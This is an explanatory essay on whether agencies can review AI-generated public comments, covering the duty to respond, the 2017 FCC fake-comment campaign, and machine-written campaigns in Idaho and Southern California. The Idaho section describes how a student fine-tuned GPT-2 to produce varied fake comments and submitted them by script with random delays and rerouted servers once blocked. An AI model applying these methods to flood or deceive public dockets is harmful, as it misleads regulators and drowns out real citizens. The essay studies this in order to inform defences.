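# Can human review keep up with AI-generated legal and administrative text?

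## What reviewers must do and how volume strains them

Many legal and administrative procedures depend on someone reading the documents submitted. Regulators read comments on draft rules, judges read briefs, legislative staff read amendments, and lawyers read the other side's draft contract. Because writing took effort, the volume of text used to be roughly proportional to the number of people who had something to say. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarize and classify it on request, have removed most of that effort. Review capacity, the amount of text a body can read and act on in the time it has, still depends largely on how many people it employs and what tools they use.

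In US federal rulemaking, agencies are legally required to consider what the public sends them, and they post much of it online. Courts can halt a rule when an agency overlooks an important point. The procedure dates to the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A speaker at the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* said that it sets the United States apart from many other developed countries, and that even people who take part in it often understand it poorly. Aida points out in *Ticking the Boxes* that Congress wrote the APA's rulemaking section, and courts have mostly interpreted it, for a world in which only humans could do the reading and writing.

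### From proposal to lawsuit

Notice-and-comment rulemaking starts when an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For rules the government classes as significant, a White House office reviews the draft before the public sees it and later reviews the final version. The proposal, the comments and the final rule all go into a docket, the public file for that rulemaking.

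The comment period then opens, and anyone interested may submit "written data, views, or arguments", in the words of the U.S. Code. Most people now do so through regulations.gov. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, randomly sampled ten proposed tax regulations for its report *Tax Regulations* (2026) and found that the public had a median of 61.5 days to respond. Submitting a comment is free and takes only the time needed to write it.

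When the comment period closes, staff sort the submissions. Read literally, the statute seems to require individual attention to every comment. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) calls that reading unworkable now that a single proceeding can draw hundreds of thousands or even millions of electronic submissions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, had already advised in 2011 that no person has to read each of many identical or nearly identical comments. Agencies therefore rely on near-duplicate detection, software that groups comments sharing most of their wording so that staff can read one for the whole group. The remaining comments go to people qualified to judge them, who may be economists, engineers or lawyers depending on the rule.

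The agency gives its answers in the preamble, the explanatory text printed before the final rule. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but Levin notes that courts would no longer accept a bare assurance that the agency considered all comments. An agency can reply once to a point that many people raised, and it often does not say who raised it. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

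After that, people whom the rule injures can sue. Someone whose only complaint is that the agency ignored their comment probably cannot, since the Supreme Court has held that a procedural lapse without a concrete injury is not grounds to sue. But Levin explains that an injured party may raise in court any issue that any commenter raised, even if the party's own comment was about something else. Any file in the docket could therefore give any future challenger a winning argument against the agency.

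### The duty to respond

The APA requires agencies to consider comments but not to answer them. Courts added that requirement. A federal appeals court held in 1977 that an agency could not leave vital questions "completely unanswered", and for decades judges treated a failure to reply as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In 2015, the Supreme Court turned the practice into a procedural duty with a single sentence in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, which said that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The case was about a different issue, and the justices did not explain how they derived the duty from the APA's text, but lower courts have followed the sentence without hesitation.

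Whether an agency must answer a comment depends on whether the comment is "significant", which roughly means that it raises a relevant point that, if true, could change the rule. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure or purely speculative, or points that are inconspicuous in a long advocacy document. These exceptions can be hard to apply. Levin describes two appeals courts that examined the same comment, a land conservancy's warning that a tax regulation might discourage donations. One court held that the Treasury had answered it too curtly, and the other held that it was too general to need an answer. A staff member who has a few minutes for such a comment can hardly be sure of sorting it correctly when two panels of judges disagreed after full briefing.

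Agencies have lost in court over small omissions. In an opinion by Judge Rao (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided with Douglas Carlson, who represented himself in challenging a five-cent increase in the price of a stamp. The postal regulator had not adequately explained the increase or responded to comments against it. Two years later the D.C. Circuit (2021) upheld a communications order on the 6 GHz radio band except for one issue, which it sent back because the agency had not properly answered broadcasters who wanted a small part of the band reserved. The court also ordered the Energy Department to address three categories of comments on efficiency standards for commercial boilers, and the dispute returned to the court the following year, as Judge Wilkins (2023) recounted.

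The most consequential omission so far is probably the one in the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines, and it expected the plan to cover 23 states. It chose pollution controls by looking for the level of spending beyond which extra money bought little extra clean air. Separate lawsuits then removed 12 of the states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions the plan was meant to address. Five justices concluded that commenters had raised the problem of whether the same controls would still make sense for the remaining states, and that EPA had offered no reasoned response. EPA had added a clause saying that the plan would continue in whichever states remained. The majority wrote that this showed awareness of the problem,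 but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The Court blocked enforcement against the challengers while the litigation went on.

Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, reviewed the comments and found very little there. The closest match was one sentence from an industry coalition, saying EPA would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it changed course on the state plans. A cement trade group had filed almost the same sentence. Barrett thought that a line without elaboration, "in a sea of thousands of pages of comments", could not have put the agency on notice. EPA had received hundreds of comments and written nearly 1,100 pages in response. She observed that even the challengers did not cite the coalition's sentence until a reply brief.

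The dissent describes more accurately what reading a docket is like. But the majority's view binds agencies, and it demands a lot of them. A commenter only has to give notice of an objection in substance, without spelling out the argument that lawyers will later make. The agency also cannot fill the gap afterwards. EPA published a detailed explanation in April 2024, but the majority refused to consider it because the Clean Air Act closes the record when the agency issues the rule. *Ohio* arose under that act, but Levin thinks its reasoning applies readily to the APA. The agency has to spot the relevant sentence before it knows what question lawyers will raise, and those lawyers can search the docket for years with that question in mind.

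### Arguments count, and their number does not

None of these cases depended on how many people made a point, and Carlson won alone. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the APA does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that rulemaking could not work as a referendum because statutes oblige agencies to weigh many factors besides public preference. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service told GAO that their legal obligations stay the same however many comments arrive.

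Under this rule, an advocacy group that sends in 50,000 copies of a letter has made its argument only once. But the agency cannot discard the letters on the ground that there are too many, since any of them might contain the kind of sentence that defeated EPA's plan.

Levin defends the duty to respond partly on grounds of efficiency. Congress once considered giving agencies a fixed checklist of topics to discuss in every rule. He prefers the present system because the people affected raise the issues that matter to them and leave out those nobody cares about. That argument is persuasive as long as raising an issue takes some effort. If software can produce forty plausible objections to any proposal in a minute, an objection is much weaker evidence that anybody cares about the issue. Levin does not discuss that possibility, though he does cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who argued in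 2010 that well-funded groups could bombard agencies with comments for strategic advantage. Nearly anyone can now produce comments on a scale that once required a law firm's budget.

### How generated text does harm

Generated text can harm a rulemaking by using up review time, giving a false picture of opinion, or burying a point that matters. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) listed fairly similar concerns, namely strained resources, damage to the perceived legitimacy of rules, and difficulty extracting useful information. That study came out before AI writing aids were in general use. ACUS advertised for consultants on processing public comments in April 2026, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked the public for information on how agencies process comments.

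Lost review time is the plainest of these harms, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. If ten thousand sincere people each ask a chatbot to put their view into words, somebody has to open ten thousand letters. A computer-generated comment, meaning one written by software whether or not a real person chose to send it, may also contain a good argument, which the agency must answer like any other.

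Even if comment counts carry no legal weight, a false picture of public opinion can do harm because people outside the agency look at the totals. Marcum and Paine describe high totals as a source of press coverage and a rough social barometer, and the Center for Progressive Reform points out that comments can inform members of Congress who have no other systematic view of what the public thinks. The best-known case of a misleading total is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 docket on net neutrality, which drew more than 20 million comments, many of them fake. Totals can mislead even without fake text. According to Marcum and Paine, people could until recently raise the regulations.gov counter of submitted comments to any number they liked.

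The harm with the worst legal consequences is that an agency misses a point buried among other comments, and the case law gives agencies little protection when this happens. The exceptions Levin lists excuse an agency for missing a point hidden inside one long document, but they do not mention a clear, short, well-argued comment that is hard to find among 99,999 others. A court might be somewhat sympathetic in that situation, but after *Ohio*, an agency would be unwise to count on it.

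### Measuring the load

A simple ratio shows when a docket outruns the people assigned to it:

load = (distinct texts × minutes per text) ÷ available staff time in minutes

If this figure is above 1, the staff can't finish on time unless they skim, find more people or hand some of the reading to machines.

If a reviewer spends four minutes on each comment, a docket of 100,000 comments takes about 6,700 hours to read. A full-time employee works about 1,750 hours a year after holidays and leave, so the reading alone takes nearly four staff-years. If 95 percent of the comments are copies of a few form letters and software removes them, the remaining 5,000 take about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks for one person. But if an LLM has reworded each of those copies so thoroughly that the software finds no matches, the agency is back to 6,700 hours of reading, even though the rewording adds no new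 arguments.

The table adds a denominator. It assumes that the agency can spare five people for three months, which gives about 2,190 hours.

| What happens to the 95,000 copies | Texts to read | Hours | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes all of them | 5,000 | 330 | 0.15 |
| Senders reword one in ten | 14,500 | 970 | 0.44 |
| Senders reword half | 52,500 | 3,500 | 1.6 |
| Senders reword all of them | 100,000 | 6,700 | 3.0 |

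The four minutes and the 1,750 hours are illustrative assumptions. Halving the reading time would halve every load in the table, but the top and bottom rows would still differ by a factor of twenty. The team falls behind once senders reword about 29 percent of the copies. Small changes in the software's removal rate also matter most when that rate is high. If it falls from 95 to 90 percent of the docket, reviewers have twice as much to read.

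In a mass comment campaign, an organization gets many people to submit identical or similar comments from a template. These campaigns used to take little work on either side, because copying saved the organizer effort and let reviewers find the comments with near-duplicate detection. With an LLM, the organizer can vary the comments with almost no extra effort. Tax officials have already encountered this, and told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point.

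The ratio leaves out a good deal. Four minutes might be enough for a citizen's letter, but it is far too little for a trade association's technical filing with appendices. At four minutes each, the hundreds of comments on the ozone plan would have taken EPA fewer than seventy hours to read, yet they ran to thousands of pages and the response to nearly 1,100. A sender can therefore also raise the load by making each text longer and more technical, which LLMs do just as readily. Besides reading, reviewers must research and write replies. That work grows with the number of distinct significant points, so inventing new objections adds to it while rewording a form letter does not.

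### How much arrives, and why

Most dockets receive far fewer than 100,000 comments. Of the ten tax proposals in GAO's sample, four received five comments or fewer. One, on religious exemptions from health coverage rules, received 11,050, more than 97 percent of all the comments in the sample.

Marcum and Paine found the same lopsidedness on a much larger scale when they analyzed 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, with 19.77 million published comments up to early November 2026. The distribution is heavy-tailed, with a few enormous dockets holding much of the total, and the tail has grown heavier over time. Published comments averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open proportionally more dockets. Two recent proposals, one on federal grants and one on whom the census should count,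 have each passed 100,000 comments, although earlier versions of both rules had attracted little notice.

The earliest figure is somewhat doubtful. Agencies moved to regulations.gov gradually after it opened in 2003, and Marcum and Paine warn that about 247,000 comments from 2006 and earlier may carry the wrong date. That is a large number compared with the roughly 370,000 comments that their average implies for all of 2000 to 2007. The later jump, from 279,000 to 1.52 million, is more reliable. Both figures also exclude agencies that run their own comment systems, such as the Federal Communications Commission, so they don't include the millions of comments on net neutrality.

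The timing of this rise does not match the arrival of AI. Volume had already grown about sixfold by the 2008 to 2015 period, before anyone was using an LLM to write to agencies, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, when almost seven of the latest period's ten years had passed. Online filing and organized campaigns were enough to produce very large dockets without AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) described high-profile rules with millions of comments and drew on a study of about 1,000 mass campaigns aimed at just 21 EPA proposals. The subject of a rule also matters. Marcum and Paine say the grants and census proposals drew attention because they departed so sharply from earlier policy.

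AI may well have added to the most recent comment totals, but the totals don't show how much. They don't record how the comments were written, and ACUS warned in 2021 that agencies struggle to tell computer-generated comments from ordinary ones. More importantly, the totals don't measure how many distinct texts staff have to read. If 50,000 people who would once have signed a form letter now send individually worded letters, the total on regulations.gov stays the same, but staff have to read 50,000 texts instead of one.

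## The fake comments on net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to a May 2021 report by New York Attorney General Letitia James. ChatGPT was not released until 2022, and the people behind the fake comments used copied text, stolen contact lists and a website that generates fake names.

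Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, broke down the fake comments by source. A campaign paid for by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million in favor of repeal. A 19-year-old student in California filed more than 7.7 million against it. Investigators never identified who sent another 1.6 million against repeal, many of which carried mailing addresses outside the United States. A law review article, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), gives the Attorney General's count of comments under false identities as only 9.3 million. That is the sum of the two groups opposing repeal, so it seems to leave out the industry's fake comments.

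### Where the names came from

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, paid for the campaign in favor of repeal. Arbel reported that the group's internal documents described the aim as giving FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover". The group hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), these companies were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that nearly all the companies made up the responses instead.

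In one of the supply chains, a political consultancy working for Broadband for America hired a second contractor, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its online ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to lend their names, but none had agreed. Investigators found that the firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016. It took about 100,000 more from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identified the firm as LCX Digital.

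The student invented commenters by combining a website that generates fake names with a disposable email service, according to TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021). In November 2017, an FCC spokesman described what was probably the same batch in a statement to Futurism, reported in *FCC Says 7.5 Million Pro-Net Neutrality Comments Were Faked*. He said that more than 7.5 million copies of one short form letter had come from about 45,000 email addresses, or roughly 167 letters per address, and that a single fake-email site had created all the addresses. According to the New Statesman (2021), the FCC's checks were so lax that one computer science student could do this on his own.

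Both operations produced falsely attributed comments, meaning comments filed under the name of someone who did not agree to them or does not exist. Those filed under a real person's name are easier to detect, because that person can find their name in the docket and object.

### Fifty cents a comment

Dividing the industry's $4.2 million by 8.5 million comments gives about 49 cents each. The legal scholar Richard Pierce put the spending at $8.2 million in a statement attached to ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), which would make the price close to a dollar each. Arbel, Axios and TidBITS all give the lower figure.

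Companies that sell access to LLMs charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A 200-word comment is about 270 tokens, so at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, writing one costs about 0.4 cents. That is less than a hundredth of what the industry paid for each fake comment in 2017. The price would have to exceed $1,800 per million tokens for the writing alone to cost as much.

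That comparison somewhat overstates the LLM's advantage, because the industry's money went on names, supposed consent and middlemen. The text was a template that cost nothing to copy, so an LLM would have saved the campaign very little. It could, however, have written a different letter for each of the 8.5 million names for about $34,000 at the same assumed price, which is less than 1 percent of the budget. At four minutes per letter, one full-time employee would need about 320 years to read them all. The offense-defense balance, meaning the cost of sending text that burdens or misleads a reviewer relative to the cost of handling it correctly, heavily favors the sender here.

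### How the fakes came to light

The first warning came within three weeks of the comment period opening on April 27, 2017. *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules* (Pressman, 2017) reported that the same comment against the rules had arrived 440,000 times, making up almost 40 percent of the docket at that point. The names appeared to come from hacked email lists.

After the comment period closed on August 30, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) analyzed 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. Only 1.3 million, about 6 percent, were unique, according to MediaPost's *Net Neutrality Commenters Used Fake Names, Temporary Emails, Canned Language*. The rest used stock language, much of it supplied by advocacy groups on both sides.

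Repetition shows that people used a common text, but not whether the person named on a letter agreed to send it. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, ran his own analysis that autumn and found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates. He noted that many came from legitimate campaigns that had given real people text to send. Fortune (2017) reported that he classed more than a million comments in favor of repeal as likely fakes. The Attorney General later counted 8.5 million fakes on that side, so even a skilled analysis of the text had identified only a fraction of them.

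The timing of submissions was another clue. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reports that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. People submitting comments individually would not produce that pattern, but an organizer who has gathered signatures honestly may also upload them in a batch, and ACUS notes that regulations.gov has an interface for doing so. A consulting firm also found that about a third of the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, which is harder to explain innocently.

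Some of the people named as commenters also denied writing the comments. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, said that someone had used their identities to express views they did not hold, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). A denial is good evidence about one comment, but someone has to search a docket of 22 million entries for their own name first. Denials could not expose the student's comments, because the commenters were invented.

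Investigators found the strongest evidence outside the docket, when they obtained the industry campaign's internal documents and traced one firm's list of supporters to a stolen database. This sort of evidence would still be available if an LLM had written the comments. But there would be no repeated text to find, and the sender could avoid the bursts by spreading submissions over several weeks.

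### Who paid

James's office reached agreements with three marketing companies in 2021 and three more in 2023. The companies paid penalties and disgorgement, which is money they had made from the work. Authorities in San Diego and Colorado received part of the money from the 2023 agreements. The last column below shows each payment divided by the number of fake comments in the FCC docket alone.

| Companies | Fake comments to the FCC | Payment | Per comment |
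|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media (2021) | about 5.4 million | over $4.4 million | about 80 cents |
| LCX (2023) | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Ifficient (2023) | over 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |
| Lead ID (2023) | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |

Ifficient was a middleman that passed on responses from other lead generators, so its total may overlap with theirs. The last column also overstates the penalty for getting caught, because at least four of the six companies had faked messages in other campaigns. LCX's fabricated responses were used in about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Insurance Journal reported. Across all the companies it examined, the Attorney General's office found more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators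 and other officials.

Together the six contractors paid about $5 million, more than the industry had spent on the campaign, but they paid it four to six years after the comment period. Broadband for America's members and the student paid nothing under these agreements. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Her report still criticized the campaign's organizers for ignoring "several significant red flags" (quoted in Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). If liability depends on direct knowledge, a sponsor has good reason to hire through intermediaries and ask few questions.

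### Did the fakes affect the repeal?

The fake comments led to calls for a delay, but the FCC refused and voted for repeal on December 14, 2017. In its order, the FCC wrote that it "did not rely on comments devoid of substance", or on identical ones that merely expressed support or opposition. It also said that the law did not require it to verify anyone's identity. The order put the number of identical comments in the "thousands", far below the actual number.

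Pai defended the decision in letters to several senators, which the FCC (2018) issued the following January. He wrote that if the agency decided by tallying comments, it would need calculators rather than commissioners. He added that verifying identities would have taken a massive amount of resources. When people complained that someone had filed a comment in their name, the FCC invited them to say so in the public record, which would add another document to the docket.

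An agency chooses what to cite, so its own account of what influenced it is hard to check. Still, Pai's claim that the totals did not drive the decision is plausible. The fakes were split fairly evenly, with about 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against it. Kao concluded that more than 99 percent of the unique human-written comments favored keeping the rules, so a commission that followed that count would have kept them.

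Even if software had removed every duplicate, reading 1.3 million unique comments at four minutes each would have taken about 87,000 hours, or 50 staff-years. The vote came three and a half months after the comment period closed, so FCC staff can hardly have given each comment that much attention. The FCC answered that it concentrated on comments with legal or policy substance, and that the rest did not stop it from finding the important issues.

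Outsiders had a harder time. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding over the previous fifteen years, wrote in a statement attached to the ACUS recommendation that the volume of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made searching for those with relevant data "well-nigh impossible". Parties to a rulemaking need to find one another's arguments in order to rebut them, so a docket that is hard to search can weaken the record even when the agency's staff know which filings to open.

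In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Decision to Rescind "Net Neutrality"* recounted. The court struck down the FCC's attempt to override state net neutrality laws. It also sent the order back because the agency had failed to consider the effects on public safety, on access to utility poles and on Lifeline, a program that subsidizes phone and internet service for low-income households, according to Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand*. Agencies that lose under the duty to respond usually lose for this reason, that they failed to address a substantive issue. The fake comments seem unlikely to have made such issues harder to spot, since software can set aside millions of copies of a form letter at once.

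*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* took a similarly calm view of rulemaking in general, concluding that such comments were not a crisis "at this time". It drew on interviews with officials at four rulemaking agencies, including the FCC, and at the office that runs the government's docket system, and it reported no known evidence of widespread substantive harm. The qualification "at this time" is important because the interviews took place in 2020, when mass comments were still mostly copies.

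### Whether the number of comments matters

The harm done by 18 million fake comments depends partly on the value 18 million real ones would have had. Pierce thinks real comments have no value if they merely state a position. In his view, the trouble with mass and fake comments stems entirely from the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a popular vote. Commenters are not a representative sample, and he wrote that no scholar who has studied the question considers the number of comments a reliable measure of public opinion. He predicted that if the belief persists, both sides will file even more comments in the next net neutrality fight, and companies with money at stake in other rules will do the same.

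Nina Mendelson, a law professor who wrote a separate statement on the same recommendation, agrees that rulemaking is not a referendum but thinks the number of comments can still be informative. Many statutes call for agencies to weigh values as well as technical facts. She gives the example of the Coast Guard, which in the early 2000s planned zones on the Great Lakes for live-fire weapons practice. The agency considered the plan justified and low in risk, but later abandoned it. Mendelson argues that a serious effort to invite comments would have revealed strong public resistance. She would treat a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag", a reason to find out who is worried and how much.

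Pierce is right that a docket makes a bad opinion poll, but this does not fully answer Mendelson, because comments can give an agency a useful warning without being representative. The warning does have to come from real people, so fake comments do more damage to her approach than to his. An agency that investigates every surge in comments can waste time on a fake one, such as the 7.7 million letters filed by a student, while an agency that ignores totals loses nothing.

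Officials also cite comment totals when it suits them. Brookings' *More than spam?* describes an EPA official who defended a clean air rule before a House committee by citing more than 800,000 supportive comments, about two-thirds of which came from organized campaigns. The same analysis argues that campaigns can draw the attention of lawmakers and the press, and can give leaders cover for policies that face political opposition. Broadband for America's planners hoped to buy almost exactly that. May thought it would be "blinking reality" to deny that both sides expected the count to affect the outcome. Their expectation does not prove that it did, since lobbyists can spend money on tactics that don't work.

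The most direct evidence on how agencies treat mass campaigns comes from *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), the study of EPA proposals mentioned earlier, by the political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues. It covers rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. The median campaign had 408 submissions, though a few huge ones pulled the average up to 10,487. The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organizations had written themselves. They checked whether EPA's published responses mentioned each one, and whether the final rule changed as the commenters had asked. To judge changes, they looked at five features of a rule: whom it covered, which substances it covered, what outcomes it required, when compliance was due, and what monitoring and reporting it required. One of Balla's co-authors summarized the results for the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

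EPA acknowledged 81 percent of campaigns and 79 percent of organizations' comments. But it referred to each organization's comment 14 times on average, compared with three times for each campaign. Changes in the final rules were consistent with what organizations requested 42 percent of the time and with what campaigns requested 26 percent. The researchers concluded that campaigns get a procedural reply but rarely change the substance of a rule.

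These figures fit Pierce's account, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of comments. Organizations' comments tend to be longer and more technical, and regulated companies often asked for changes such as a later deadline, which an agency can grant without rethinking the rule. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly wanted stricter rules. Brookings found that 57 percent of a separate set of EPA campaigns from 2007 to 2014 urged the agency to finish the rule as proposed, and success is hard to measure when a campaign asks for no change. A better test would compare similar requests made with and without a mass comment campaign. It would still miss any effect on Congress or the press, because it would look only at the text of the final rule.

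## Machine-written comments in Idaho and Southern California

Most of the fake comments on net neutrality were copies, so analysts could find many of them by looking for repeated text. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, tested whether a federal agency would accept fake comments that were each worded differently. He had been studying how advocacy groups influence policy, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). He realized that a bot, a program that automates online tasks, could easily flood the comment forms those groups relied on.

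### The Idaho experiment

Weiss chose a docket on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. A state that wants to depart from the federal Medicaid rules must ask the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) for a waiver, and CMS takes public comments before it decides. These comments can matter in court in much the same way as comments in notice-and-comment rulemaking, though the waiver process is not rulemaking of that kind. Weiss pointed out in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that courts had already blocked similar plans in three states over a failure to consider comments showing that the plans would undermine Medicaid's purpose.

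Weiss generated his comments with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI. He downloaded 18,896 real comments on similar plans in 17 other states, removed the duplicates, and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. He then trained the model further on this collection, and it produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Someone using a current model would need to discard far fewer.

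Weiss used a script on an old laptop to submit comments through the online form one at a time, with a random wait between them. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from his IP address. He sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. In just over four days, the site accepted all 1,001 comments, or 55.3 percent of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss told CMS about the comments on the first business day after the comment period closed, and withdrew them.

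He put the cost at less than $100, or under ten cents a comment. The broadband industry's fake comments in 2017 cost about 49 cents each. CMS staff would have needed about 67 hours to read his comments at four minutes each.

Weiss also tested whether people could recognize the bot comments. He recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and screened them with six easy examples. The 108 people who got at least five right then judged 20 comments each, drawn at random from 50 bot comments and 50 that other people had filed. On average they were right 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They called 69 percent of the bot comments human, and 67 percent of the human ones.

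The raters were not agency staff and spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Weiss had also selected the better bot comments and used only short texts. A Medicaid specialist with more time might have done better, though it is not obvious what they would have looked for. The human comments that raters most often mistook for a bot's were short or clumsy, and one still contained the template placeholder "[Insert Comment Here]".

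A reviewer can judge a general argument about work requirements on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. Personal testimony is harder to judge. One of the bot's comments claimed to come from a social worker with more than 35 years of experience in Idaho, and another from a diabetic parent worried about paying for medicine, but neither person existed. An agency that gives weight to such accounts has to know that someone lived through them, which it can't learn from the text.

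CMS later said it had added safeguards in response to the experiment but declined to discuss them, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023). Weiss's script filled in only the comment box, so he did not need to use anyone else's name. In Southern California, the main dispute is about the use of people's names.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7-5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura explained in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have had to raise electric heat pumps' share of heater sales to 30 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and pay a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The rules would not have banned gas. The district expected them to prevent about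 2,500 early deaths.

Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. At four minutes each, 20,000 emails would take about 1,300 hours to read, or three-quarters of one employee's working year.

For an article that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Los Angeles Times reporters used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". District staff corroborated the records. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, where he said CiviClick had guaranteed results and reached its targets early in two rounds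 of outreach.

Klink did not answer questions about who paid or how much, so the price of each email is unknown. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the region's gas utility. That gives a plausible motive but does not show that Sempra paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the same sponsored article that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4 percent responded, which seems possible for people already on such a list.

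District staff had noticed some odd messages. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is not strong evidence that the messages were fake, since a platform might also send genuine messages from one account.

The district's cybersecurity team then wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorized them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had, and three said they knew nothing about the letters. The district concluded that it had too few answers to judge the whole batch.

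News coverage has treated the episode as a case of AI-generated comments swinging a vote. Supporting that account requires separate evidence that software wrote the emails, that the people named on them had not agreed, and that the emails changed the result.

### The evidence for AI

The evidence that the campaign used AI is mostly CiviClick's advertising, which offers clients AI help with writing custom letters. The Los Angeles Times article said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline on the republished version. Clevinger has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, although he told Takemura that the company offers them for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial.

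Nothing made public so far settles whether each email came from a template, a model or the person who signed it, though CiviClick's own records could. Close reading is unlikely to help, since Weiss's raters did poorly at identifying text from a much weaker model. The answer matters less than the publicity suggests, because a resident who has software write a letter and chooses to send it has still commented.

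### What counts as consent

Klink says the campaign educated constituents about the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. That implies that the senders agreed, but doesn't specify what they agreed to. An earlier CiviClick campaign in North Carolina shows why this matters.

The seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, received hundreds of nearly identical emails supporting 24 miles of new gas pipeline. One came from an address beginning "sexdemon". E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* reported that when two commissioners wrote back, their constituents told them they hadn't sent the emails and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

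The campaign's side responded that constituents had sent the messages themselves through a web page, where each could check a draft first. But Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) reports that an employee of Williams, the pipeline company, told the board that people had opted in on the basis that they supported energy infrastructure and reliable energy. When commissioners pressed him, he did not confirm that every sender had agreed to the specific message sent under their name.

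Someone who ticked a box in favor of reliable energy, perhaps months earlier, could truthfully deny knowing about a letter on a pipeline, even though the campaign could truthfully cite the box as permission. If CiviClick's Californian database works in a similar way, some of the three denials may have come from people who had given very broad permission, not people whose support was invented. The board would have been misled either way, because it took each email as one resident's view of these particular rules.

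### What five replies can show

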